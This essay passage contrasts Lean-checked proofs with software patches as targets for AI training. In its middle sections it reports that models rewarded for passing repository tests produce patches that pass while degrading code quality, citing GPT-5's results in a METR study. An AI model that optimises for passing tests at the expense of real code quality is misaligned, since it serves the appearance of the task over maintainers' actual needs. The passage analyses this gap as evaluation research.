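Mathematical proofs can be checked much more completely than software. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem holds in every case the statement covers, whereas software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. For example, the Django patch that locks some users out would pass if no test covered those users. Engineers can also prove programs correct, but only against an exact specification, and nobody has an exact specification of what makes code easy for the next maintainer to change.

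An ugly proof also does less harm than an ugly patch. A proof checked in Lean can settle a question even if it is too long for anyone to read through, but other programmers have to work around a bad patch for as long as it stays in the project.

The contrast between proofs and patches is weaker for proofs in ordinary language, which need human referees just as patches need maintainers. Mathematicians also want to understand a result, and Lean can't check whether they do. But a correct proof has value even before anyone understands it, whereas a patch that passes its tests may make the software worse.

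This difference affects how far contest success carries over. In mathematics, developers can use the same checker to reward a model for proving an olympiad problem or an open one, so training for one is close to training for the other. In programming, a contest judge's tests cover nearly everything that matters about a contest program, but rewarding a model for passing a repository's tests leaves out much of what maintainers object to.

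GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. In METR's study, its patches passed the tests about as often as those of the Claude models of its time, but their code quality was substantially worse. Its time horizon on these tasks was 39 minutes when measured by the tests, but about two minutes when measured by the maintainers' decisions, which was no better than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the year before. These horizons are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length, and a single model does not establish a trend. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from the contest that GPT-5 wrote code maintainers would want.

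Complete checking also means that failed attempts take up no one's time. If a model attempts 1,000 open problems in Lean and solves ten, the checker finds the ten automatically. Suppose instead that it attempts 1,000 repository tasks, 500 patches pass the tests and half of those are acceptable. A maintainer who spends 15 minutes on each of the 500 will need 125 hours to find the 250 good ones. That may well be worth it, but the review time grows with every attempt. A model can therefore produce famous theorems with a low success rate, but it needs a high one to do useful software work.

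Some engineering tasks have a nearly complete check, so the dividing line is not strictly between mathematics and software. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task resembles a heuristic programming contest and is also a small piece of real AI research. Contest results were a much better guide to what AI would soon be able to do on this kind of work than on ordinary changes to a shared code base.
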